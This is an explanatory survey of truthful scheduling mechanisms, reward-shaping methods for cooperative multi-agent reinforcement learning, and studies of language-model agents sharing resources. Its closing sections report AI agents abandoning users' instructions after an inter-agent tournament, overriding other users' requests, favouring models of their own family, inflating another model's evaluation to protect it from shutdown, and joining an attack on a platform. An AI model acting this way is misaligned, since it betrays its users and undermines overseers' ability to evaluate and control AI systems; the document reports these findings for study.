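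Truthfulness makes it hard to do better. Suppose two machines each need 1 hour for any of four jobs, and the mechanism gives them two jobs each. Machine 1 then becomes so fast at its own two jobs that they take almost no time, and slightly slower at the other two. A truthful mechanism cannot change machine 1's assignment, because its current jobs now suit it even better. Machine 2 therefore still works for 2 hours while machine 1 is almost idle, although moving one job to machine 1 would cut the largest load to about 1 hour. Similar changes from any other starting division also make the largest load twice the smallest possible.

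Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism for m machines can guarantee a ratio better than m. Over two decades, the best lower bound rose only from 2 to 3. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) then proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. The result holds however much computing power the mechanism has.

Their proof uses jobs that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. Each job has a threshold, and one of the two machines gets the job if it reports a time below that threshold. They show that enough of these jobs will contain a "star", in which a central machine shares one job with each of the other m − 1 machines. Each of the other machines could do its shared job in about the same time z, while the central machine's thresholds add up to about (m − 1)z. When the central machine's times are just below the thresholds, the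 mechanism gives it all the shared jobs at once. Adding a job of length z that only the central machine can do brings its load to about mz, whereas the best schedule would take only about z because the other machines would do the shared jobs.

### Tossing coins

A randomised mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty gives each agent its highest average utility, whatever the others report. In November 2026, Wang, Xu and Zhang, in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, proved with the help of GPT-6 Astra that even these mechanisms cannot guarantee a ratio below (m + 1)/2 for m machines. The previous lower bound, 2 − 1/m, left open the possibility that randomisation might keep the ratio small for any number of machines.

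The main idea again uses a star, in which the central machine has one job that only it can do and shares one job with each of the other m − 1 machines. Every job takes 1 hour. The best schedule gives each shared job to the outer machine, so every load is 1. But if the mechanism assigned each shared job without using information about the other jobs, it would have no basis for distinguishing the two machines, and a rule that treats machines alike would give the job to each with probability ½. The central machine's expected load would then be 1 + (m − 1)/2 = (m + 1)/2.

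A cleverer mechanism would allocate all the jobs jointly and, when the central machine is overloaded, give the shared jobs to the others. The hard part is showing that truthfulness prevents this. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) explains the reasoning for three machines. After some averaging that preserves truthfulness and the guarantee, the probability that a machine gets a job equals its probability when that job is alone, plus a separate correction for each other job. If the average correction were 0.01, adding 200 jobs of the same kind would raise the average probability by 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The average correction must therefore be zero. With more machines, several jobs can affect the probability jointly, and the average becomes a polynomial in the number of added jobs. The same conclusion holds because a polynomial that always stays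 between 0 and 1 must be constant.

*Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound in a different way. It also gives a mechanism whose ratio is close to m/2 when m is large and which stays truthful even if the agents know the coin tosses in advance. Randomisation can therefore reduce the worst-case loss by about half at most.

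Li's mechanism attains the bound exactly for seven or more machines. It assigns each job at random among the machines that report at most twice the shortest reported time, with probabilities inversely proportional to the square of each machine's reported time. It also coordinates the draws so that jobs spread out. For example, if two identical machines each have an even chance of getting each of two one-hour jobs, independent draws give an expected largest load of 1.5 hours. Choosing at random between the two schedules that separate the jobs keeps every chance at one half and lowers that load to 1 hour.

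### Where the limits loosen

These ratios describe the worst case when each owner has a separate secret for every job. Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos showed in 2001 that, if computing time is ignored, a truthful mechanism can minimise the largest load exactly when the designer knows how long the jobs are and each owner's only secret is its machine's speed. When the secret is a single number, payments can make a scheduling rule truthful as long as reporting a higher speed never gets a machine less work. Minimising the largest load can meet this condition because a good schedule sends more work to faster machines.

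The same test shows which divisions of the computing hour can be truthful. Suppose A's utility is at and B's is b(1 − t), where a and b are private. Payments can support a rule only if A's share never falls when a rises. Alpha-fairness with a positive α sets

t/(1 − t) = (a/b)^((1−α)/α).

If α is below 1, A's share grows with a, and the right payments can get agents to report truthfully. If α is 1, the split is even whatever the agents report, so no payments are needed. If α is above 1, A's share shrinks as a grows, and no payments can get agents to report truthfully. A designer can therefore use any welfare function from the sum to the product, but those closer to maximin reward agents for claiming that they get little out of each minute.

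Milder restrictions also help with scheduling. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a result by Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy for jobs that take one of two known times, "low" or "high", on each machine. In this setting, a truthful mechanism without randomisation can guarantee a ratio of 2 for any number of machines, but none can guarantee a ratio below 1.1.

It also helps to know the probabilities of the machines' possible times. Christodoulou and colleagues report that under certain assumptions about these probabilities, including symmetry, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule's ratio grows only about as fast as log m / log log m. Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg designed a mechanism for the Bayesian setting whose largest load is at most twice that of the best truthful mechanism. The best truthful mechanism's largest load may still be well above that of the best schedule.

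## Training agents to weigh the group's welfare

A mechanism is designed to make honesty the best choice for agents whose goals are fixed, but a designer who trains the agents can also change their goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the agent expected. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. Each agent's payoff is its return, which also depends on the other agents' policies, and these keep changing as those agents learn.

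Researchers often test such agents on two games in which players move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and apples stop growing when there is too much of it. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent earns more by eating while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents that learn only from their own rewards usually do badly in both games.

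### Changing the rewards

The simplest remedy is to mix a team reward into each agent's own. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent k the reward

αₖ × (team reward) + (1 − αₖ) × (own reward).

Suppose that by switching away from the action that is best for the team, an agent would gain g for itself and reduce the team's reward by l. It has no reason to switch if αl ≥ (1 − α)g, or equivalently if α ≥ g/(g + l). In our Prisoner's Dilemma, with the total payoff as the team reward, α is the altruism level from before and the threshold is again ½.

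The best team outcome can therefore be stable even if agents keep some interest in their own rewards. Durugkar and colleagues found that keeping some of this interest can also improve learning. In one experiment, four predators had to surround their prey on a grid, and each predator's own reward favoured a particular style of hunting. With the best mixture found, which put weights of only 0.09 to 0.35 on the team reward, the predators caught the prey in about 18 steps, less than half the time of the strongest baseline. A likely reason is that the predators received the team reward only at the end of a hunt, but received their own rewards throughout. This can't be the whole explanation, because some mixing helped even when the predators' own preference was to move at random. The predators also shared a task and differed in how they preferred to hunt, which is an easier problem than a conflict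 of interest.

Different priorities can also help agents divide roles. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two cars at a junction without traffic lights. If both put speed first, they may crash, and if both put safety first, they wait.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the rewards in another way. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain how people behave in experiments. With N agents and rewards r, agent i's utility is

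uᵢ = rᵢ − [a/(N − 1)] × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [b/(N − 1)] × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The number a measures how much the agent dislikes being behind (envy), and b measures how much it dislikes being ahead (guilt). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector now gets 4 − 3b, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at least ⅓. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whatever a and b are, because an agent that cooperated alone would earn less and also fall behind.

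In a longer game, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards step by step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues had each agent compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents produced far more apples than selfish groups, with two of the five regularly cleaning the river. Envy didn't help there, but in Harvest a single envious agent could stop the others from overharvesting by fining them. Each fine took 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's, and the fines used up much of what the group gained.

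Guilt and envy worked partly because they gave agents immediate feedback about harm that would otherwise show up much later. Delaying this feedback removed the benefit. Guilt-prone agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology. They described a distribution of rewards by the angle

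θ = arctan(the others' average reward / own reward),

and gave each agent a target angle θ*. Its utility is its own reward minus w × |θ* − θ|, where w sets the strength of the preference. An agent with a target of 0° wants to have everything, one with a target of 45° wants to have as much as the others have on average, and one with a target of 90° wants the others to have everything.

They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table shows the average total return of a group:

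| Target angles in the population | Version of Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | 588 | −10 |
| **All 45°** | 666 | 1 |
| **All 90°** | 1,553 | 564 |
| **Varied, averaging 75°** | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The altruistic populations earned far more than the selfish ones, but most of the reward went to a few agents. In Cleanup, a population whose agents had somewhat different targets earned over three times as much as one whose agents all had a target of 90°.

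The angle is an awkward measure of welfare because it ignores the size of the payoffs. Payoffs of (3, 3) and (2, 2) both give 45°, so the agent prefers the first only because its own reward is higher. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would leave the angles unchanged, so the social part of the utility would matter only a tenth as much relative to the agent's own reward.

These methods date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers still use them as components and baselines. None of them directly maximises a welfare function of all the agents' returns.

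### When every agent receives the total

A designer who wants the highest total return could give every agent the sum of all rewards. This removes the conflict of interest, but the agents may still fail to learn good policies.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) studied this in InvestESG, a simulation of a century of investment under climate change. Companies choose how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors choose which companies to fund. Each company pays the full cost of its own spending, but all companies share the benefit. At the simulation's original settings, even investors who cared almost only about the climate barely changed the outcome. The researchers therefore made the spending 70 times as effective, which created a social dilemma.

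They then trained agents on summed rewards, keeping the initial capital the same as they added agents. With two companies and two investors, the agents found good policies. Larger groups settled on worse ones, so their total wealth was lower than other agents achieved in the same simulation.

Duque and colleagues suspect that the cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward. Suppose an agent's better action adds 1 to the total, while each other agent's experiments randomly add or subtract 1. The random part has a standard deviation of about 1.7 with three other agents and about 10 with 99, so the agent would need 33 times as many trials in the larger group to detect its own effect equally well. Agents may also learn to do nothing. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann,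 2026) calls this the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that contributes little still gets high rewards because its teammates succeed. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) had raised the same problem with rewarding agents for one another's well-being.

One solution is to compare the result with what would have happened if only one agent had acted differently. If A and B both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total is 6. If A had defected, the total would have been 5, so A's choice to cooperate gets a credit of 1. Xia and Herrmann use a version of this method that calculates a separate credit for each of the team's objectives. The comparison removes much of the noise without changing which action is best, just as the amount Mᵢ in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule doesn't affect the best report.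 But the method requires a central program with access to every agent's observations and actions during training.

In InvestESG, Duque and colleagues had more success with Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. Each agent adds the other agents' advantages to its own, weighted by how well its own recent actions have gone. Agents trained this way reached high total wealth in groups of up to ten. In the main comparison, all companies shared one neural network and all investors shared another. This may have made learning easier, although it made the standard method worse.

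### Using the logarithms of returns

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced the sum with Nash welfare. In a one-round game with payoffs pᵢ, agent i maximises

log pᵢ + α × (the sum of log pⱼ over the other agents).

An α of 0 makes the agent selfish, and an α of 1 makes it maximise the product of everyone's payoffs.

To find the α that makes mutual cooperation stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the other agent cooperates. Cooperating is then worth log R + α log R, and defecting is worth log T + α log S. Cooperation is at least as good when

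α ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26. It was ½ when agents added up payoffs. It is lower with logarithms because a lone defector raises its own payoff by only a third but cuts its victim's by two thirds.

Even when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, the agents may not reach it. If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth log 1 + α log 4 and defecting is worth (1 + α) log 2. Defecting is better for every α below 1, and the two are equal at α = 1 because the payoffs multiply to 4 in both outcomes. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium for every α up to 1. With sums of raw payoffs, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium once α exceeds ½. Logarithms make cooperation easier to sustain in this game but may make it harder to reach.

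The threshold also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the original game's equilibria unchanged but raises the threshold to about 0.44. As the added constant grows, the threshold approaches ½.

For longer games, Xu and colleagues replace each payoff with the agent's expected return. Nash welfare counts equal percentage gains equally, so their learning rule divides the effect on each agent by that agent's current expected return.

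They tested this on Cleanup with seven agents. When every agent maximised the sum of returns, only two learned to harvest, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode, with a Gini index near 0.8. When every agent maximised the sum of logarithms, the group ate about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly. Training agents to maximise the total therefore produced only a third of the total that training on logarithms did. The better policies were available to both groups, so this is a failure of learning and gives no reason to reject the sum as a welfare function.

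Full altruism (α = 1) wasn't the best setting with logarithms either. It produced the fewest apples of the levels that Xu and colleagues compared using their more stable algorithm, and α = 0.7 produced the most. They suggest that agents with a lower α are more willing to harvest for themselves, but that agents that are too selfish don't coordinate on cleaning.

The paper does not prove that learning converges, and its algorithm departs from the theory it derives. Episodes in the experiments lasted only 100 steps, and apples grew quickly enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so we don't know whether the advantage would hold if apples were scarce.

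### When a high total leaves one agent with nothing

Inequity aversion and social value orientation normally require each agent to know the others' rewards, which is unrealistic for cars from competing manufacturers. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) let agents see the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the same model to estimate the rewards it would have received in another agent's place.

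They tested the idea on three games. In the main experiments, Escape Room and Cleanup had five agents each, and Harvest had seven. In Escape Room, at least three agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that those at the door can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. For each kind of learner, they tried many settings and chose the best by total return and the best by Nash welfare. They then trained new agents from scratch with the chosen settings in eight new runs.

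Across all the settings tested in Cleanup, agents that saw the true rewards of others did better on total return, while agents that estimated those rewards did better on Nash welfare. With the learner that had the highest total return, the agents ate 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent got nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Nash welfare, measured as a geometric mean with a small adjustment for zeros, was 70, compared with an average return of about 300.

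The most equal learner combined estimated rewards with inequity aversion and a prediction of each agent's future returns. It produced about 12% fewer apples, but each agent got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Its Nash welfare was 270. A designer who looked only at the total would have chosen the first learner and might not have noticed that one agent gained nothing.

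Predicting future returns matters because a running total of past rewards can be misleading. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Agents that saw the true rewards and strongly disliked being ahead stopped eating altogether. But when agents saw only part of the map, predictions of future returns became unreliable and the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating.

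Nash welfare also needs care. In Harvest, it was highest for a control group whose agents ignored one another. In Escape Room, every learner that opened the door left the same agents at the lever in every episode. When the agents had a record of past returns, they shared the lever work, but their total return fell to about a quarter of the best possible.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried a version of Cleanup in which two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. These two ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the return. An agent that judges others by its own rewards cannot detect such differences, but agents that saw the true rewards didn't correct for them either.

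### Expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns

When returns are uncertain, a designer can average over the possible returns before or after applying the welfare function. The order doesn't matter for the sum, because the expected total equals the total of the expected returns. It does matter for the product, the minimum and every other nonlinear welfare function.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) studies one learning agent that serves several users. Suppose one policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than ½. If Nash welfare is the geometric mean, the first policy scores ½ when we average each user's returns before calculating welfare, so it narrowly wins. If we instead calculate the welfare of each outcome and then average, the first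 policy scores 0 and the second still scores slightly less than ½. The same choice between equal chances and equal results arose in Diamond's coin toss.

Xu and colleagues apply the logarithm to expected returns, and Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before they calculate Nash welfare. Both therefore give full credit to agents that take turns at an unpleasant job. Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare because they didn't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. Averaging first seems reasonable if the same users return every day, but not if each episode involves different people.

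Expected welfare also makes learning harder because past rewards can affect which option is best. The agent can ignore them when welfare is the sum of users' rewards, since they add the same amount to every option, but with the product, the value of giving a user another unit depends on what users already have.

An example from Fan and colleagues shows how much an agent can lose by ignoring the past. One of n users, picked at random, gets a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out, and everyone else gets 1. If it leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that user ends up with nothing and Nash welfare is 0.

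A standard policy depends only on the current state, which is the same whichever user received the first reward. It can leave out the right user only by luck, with probability 1/n, so its expected welfare is 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 users. A policy that also depends on who received the first reward always achieves a welfare of 1.

Averaging the returns before computing welfare hides the problem. An agent that leaves out a user at random gives each user an expected return of 1/n in the first stage and 1 − 1/n in the second, for a total of 1. The welfare of the expected returns is then 1, the same as for the policy with a memory, even though this agent nearly always leaves a user with nothing.

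Fan and colleagues developed an algorithm that tracks what each user has received and stores an estimate of each user's future rewards for every situation and action. It adds the two for each user and picks the action that gives the highest welfare. They proved that the stored estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is the best one. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, because such an algorithm could hand out indivisible goods one at a time and so solve the allocation problem already known to be hard. Efficient algorithms can maximise the welfare of expected returns when there are few enough situations to list.

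In a simulated taxi service, the algorithm achieved higher Nash welfare than any fixed set of weights on the users' rewards. No set of weights led the taxi to serve every route, because a weighted sum kept favouring the easiest ones. Learning slowed as the number of routes increased.

### Contracts and payments between learners

Changing an agent's rewards requires its owner's cooperation, and a company has little reason to train its trading agent to weigh competitors' welfare. Contracts can instead change the payoffs of the agents' actions while leaving the agents selfish.

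*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) studies learning agents that can agree to binding transfers of reward. Suppose A and B sign a contract before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

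Each agent now gains ½ by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice. Both agents have a reason to sign, since they get 3 each with the contract and 2 each without it. When both cooperate, neither pays the other.

More generally, the paper proves that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a principal instead uses contracts to pay learning agents according to the results of their actions.

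Contracts can also settle the dispute over the hour of computing time. Suppose the agents will split it evenly if they don't agree, which gives A a payoff of 2 and B a payoff of ½. A could buy B's half hour, which is worth 2 to A and ½ to B. At a price of 1.25, the payoffs are 2.75 for A and 1.25 for B, so both gain and the total rises from 2.5 to 4. This assumes that a payment takes as much utility from A as it gives to B. A designer can arrange such a transfer between two programs during training, but agents with different owners need something like money.

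Contracts help a designer who wants the highest total, but how the gains are divided depends on bargaining power and on what happens without an agreement. B would accept any price above ½, so if A can make a final offer, A keeps almost all of the extra 1.5. A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma could likewise make B pay nearly 1 for A's cooperation, leaving B barely better off than under mutual defection. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also implies that agents whose values are private will miss some worthwhile deals.

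A contract has to specify which actions trigger a payment, and someone has to enforce it. Other researchers have tried to make payments arise during learning, but some of their methods fix the size of the payment, which may be too small if rewards in the environment grow. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which agents learn how much to pay one another. The method led to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but worked less well after the researchers rescaled the payoffs without changing the game's structure. Inequity aversion failed with both sets of payoffs, and the researchers note that it needs careful tuning.

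Their own method, DRIVE, transfers reward between agents based on the difference in their rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that amount from its own average reward and sends back the difference, which both agents use to adjust their rewards. In one round of our Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector with 4 would receive a reply of 1 − 4 = −3 from its victim. If only the defector had announced its reward, its reward would fall to 1 and the victim's would rise to 4. Cooperating would then give an agent a higher reward than defecting, whatever the other agent did.

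Multiplying all rewards by the same number also multiplies the payments, so the incentive to cooperate remains. Altmann and colleagues found that agents kept cooperating when rewards changed during training. They prove that the method favours cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that learning converges. The method also depends on agents reporting honestly. In the example, a victim that reported an average of 0 instead of 1 would collect 4 instead of 3, so agents that could learn what to report would have a reason to lie.

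## How language-model agents divide resources and treat one another

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest learned to play one game from rewards that researchers had chosen. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already have tendencies from their general training, and users direct them with written instructions. Usually nobody has specified which welfare function a model should use to divide resources, so researchers have to infer one from its choices.

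### Assigning work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it was the mayor of a small town and asked it to allocate jobs fairly and efficiently among twelve workers, which were weaker language models. The jobs were maths problems and questions that require combining several facts. Workers earned a commission for each job, even if they failed at it, and the mayor could give a failed job to another worker. After each assignment, the mayor saw every worker's record and the current level of inequality.

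The test used 63 sequences of 50 jobs. The researchers grouped the jobs so that the same workers did well throughout a sequence, which made it costly to give everyone a turn. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini index of the number of jobs each worker got, and efficiency as correct answers divided by computing cost. The score is the product of the two. (The published scores differ slightly from the product of the published averages.)

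| Who assigned the jobs | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness rule** | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| **Efficiency rule** | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| **DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model)** | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| **Random assignment** | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| **Grok 4** | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| **GPT-5 High (lowest model)** | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| **One of the six best workers** | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

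The fairness rule assigns each job to the worker who has had the fewest so far, and breaks ties in favour of the worker with the best returns. The efficiency rule assigns each job to one of the few workers with the best returns. Both rules outscored all 20 models, and random assignment outscored 15 of them.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" orientation, because they accept severe inequality for the sake of productivity. All 20 models did spread the jobs less equally than random assignment. But a utilitarian accepts inequality in exchange for a larger total, and these models gained little efficiency. The most efficient model, Hunyuan-TurboS, reached an efficiency of 69, compared with 122 for the efficiency rule. If we had used the fairness rule in a random 55% of the sequences and the efficiency rule in the rest, we could expect an average fairness of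 0.64 and an efficiency of 76, both higher than any model achieved.

This looks more like poor judgement than a welfare function. The mayor began with a table of each worker's results on standard tests, and many low-scoring models kept relying on it. The number of jobs Grok 4 gave each worker correlated at 0.88 with those test results, but at only 0.26 with the worker's actual returns. Its allocation was both less equal and less efficient than the fairness rule's. When the researchers limited models to one sentence of reasoning, most of them allocated jobs less equally. The paper describes this as a shift towards utilitarianism, but its detailed results show that efficiency fell for four of the nine models.

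The instructions also had a large effect. Promising a reward for equality, or threatening a penalty for inequality, raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points. A preference that changes this easily is weak evidence that a model holds an ethical theory.

The score is a questionable welfare function. It resembles the generalised Gini function that multiplies average utility by 1 minus the Gini index, but its two factors describe different things. The Gini index covers the workers' commissions, while efficiency measures what the town gets for its computing costs. The score leaves out the workers' total income. A mayor who wanted to maximise that total would give jobs to workers who were likely to fail, because each reassignment pays another commission.

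Shi and colleagues multiplied efficiency by fairness so that nobody could score well by sacrificing one for the other. The efficiency rule nevertheless sacrificed fairness and scored higher than every model. Its fairness was 0.25, the same as if three of the twelve workers had shared all the jobs equally. The compromise rule, which chose among the six best workers, scored lowest of all.

The 20 models date from March to September 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the ranking is out of date. The problems with the score would remain for any set of models.

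### Commons and public goods

In some experiments, language models share a resource and each has a reason to take too much. The best-known early example is GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Each month the agents harvest from a common stock and then talk, and what they leave grows back. If a stock of 100 doubles every month, for example, they can take 50 between them without shrinking it. The highest survival rate of any model was below 54%, and agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22%. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last four months longer.

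*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that had to contribute to a common pool, rather than limit what they took from one as in GovSim. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven share one pool, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so a selfish agent contributes nothing.

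In each round, agents could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. An agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away. Each agent would receive 52 tokens if all cooperated fully and 40 if all free-rode, including a separate allowance for sanctions.

| Model | Average contribution | Share who gave 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
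| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The last three rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the ordinary models, and o1-mini's answers often included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. However, o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more, based on only one run of the high-effort version. The ordinary and reasoning models also differ in other aspects of their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

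Contributions alone are a poor measure of welfare here. The high-effort agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens each with an average contribution of 12.6 and no punishment. They earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed, because each punishment destroys four tokens. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another. People in the experiment that inspired this one punished more often than they rewarded, while every language model did the opposite.

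In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT models played ten rounds with multipliers of 1.1, 2 and 2.9. They cooperated more when the multiplier was higher, as we would hope. But cooperation also collapsed faster when the researchers wrote the game in Vietnamese instead of English, although the payoffs were the same. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a study in which contributions stayed the same even when the public good returned nothing. Such agents would look cooperative in an ordinary test, but would also contribute when it benefited no one.

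Group size also affects how agents can respond to one another. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) points out that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can respond directly to its one partner. In a group, withholding a contribution hurts the cooperators as well as the free rider.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that in a 2026 benchmark called CoopEval, frontier models defected by default unless they had mechanisms such as contracts. This fits the earlier result that selfish learners can cooperate once they can sign binding agreements. It also suggests that designers should not count on models to cooperate without such mechanisms.

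### Whose welfare counts

In these games, only the agents have payoffs. An agent that works for a user is supposed to serve that user's interests, and the user may never see what it gave away. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four everyday settings with simulated users, including a shared budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A team leader and clearly stated priorities helped with the budget, but no single remedy worked in every setting.

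Agents can also settle a conflict efficiently among themselves and still fail their users. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of a model told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. In some runs, copies of Mythos 5 organised a tournament to see whose version performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The tournament avoided hours of sabotage, but the users whose copies lost had not agreed to it.

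Cassel and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) for welfare regard, which they define as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm another. They used seven settings. In one, an agent has filled a shared computing queue with jobs that it must finish by a deadline, and a newcomer cannot run anything unless the agent gives up some of its places. In another, the agent manages a subagent that receives hostile comments, and in a third it designs an experiment that might harm another model. On average across the settings, Opus showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32%.

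Opus and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, whereas Grok treated other Grok models worse. To find out what Opus was responding to, the researchers switched the labels in a task where agents compete for resources. Opus gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8" in 51% of cases, but to a real Opus 4.8 labelled "GPT-5.5" in only 15%. It rated the two models about equally capable. Opus usually said that it shared with agents labelled Claude because this was efficient, and that it refused others because it had to focus on its task.

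A welfare function with this bias violates anonymity, and the bias would harm people. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT than to those represented by Claude, and the customers might never learn why.

Opus did weigh trade-offs in a more defensible way. When monitoring conversations between agents, it could step in if one was abusive, but this left other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three conversations would go unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose towards 200. (These figures cover the three test conversations, out of six, in which the number affected its decision.) A designer who adds up benefits would want this pattern, though we can't tell from it which benefits Opus was counting.

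Giving up places in the queue raises the same question, because the places belong to the agent's user, whose jobs now finish later. Delaying an unimportant job to let an urgent one run increases the sum of the users' utilities, but it is a breach of duty if the agent owes its user undivided loyalty. Counting the agents' own welfare would complicate matters further, because nobody has established that they have any, and anyone could multiply an agent's weight in a plain sum by a thousand by launching a thousand copies of it.

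Help among agents can also harm others, so a high altruism level is desirable only if the agents care about the right group. Cassel and colleagues cite *Peer Preservation*, a 2026 study in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation. They also discuss the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed their participation partly to "a general inclination to help their peers". It is unclear whether concern for the peers' welfare played a part. The same problem exists in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation between the prisoners is good for them and bad for the prosecutor.

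The study measures behaviour, so it can't show that concern for others caused the help. It also mostly tests agents in pairs, and larger groups may behave differently.

### When other people might be using AI

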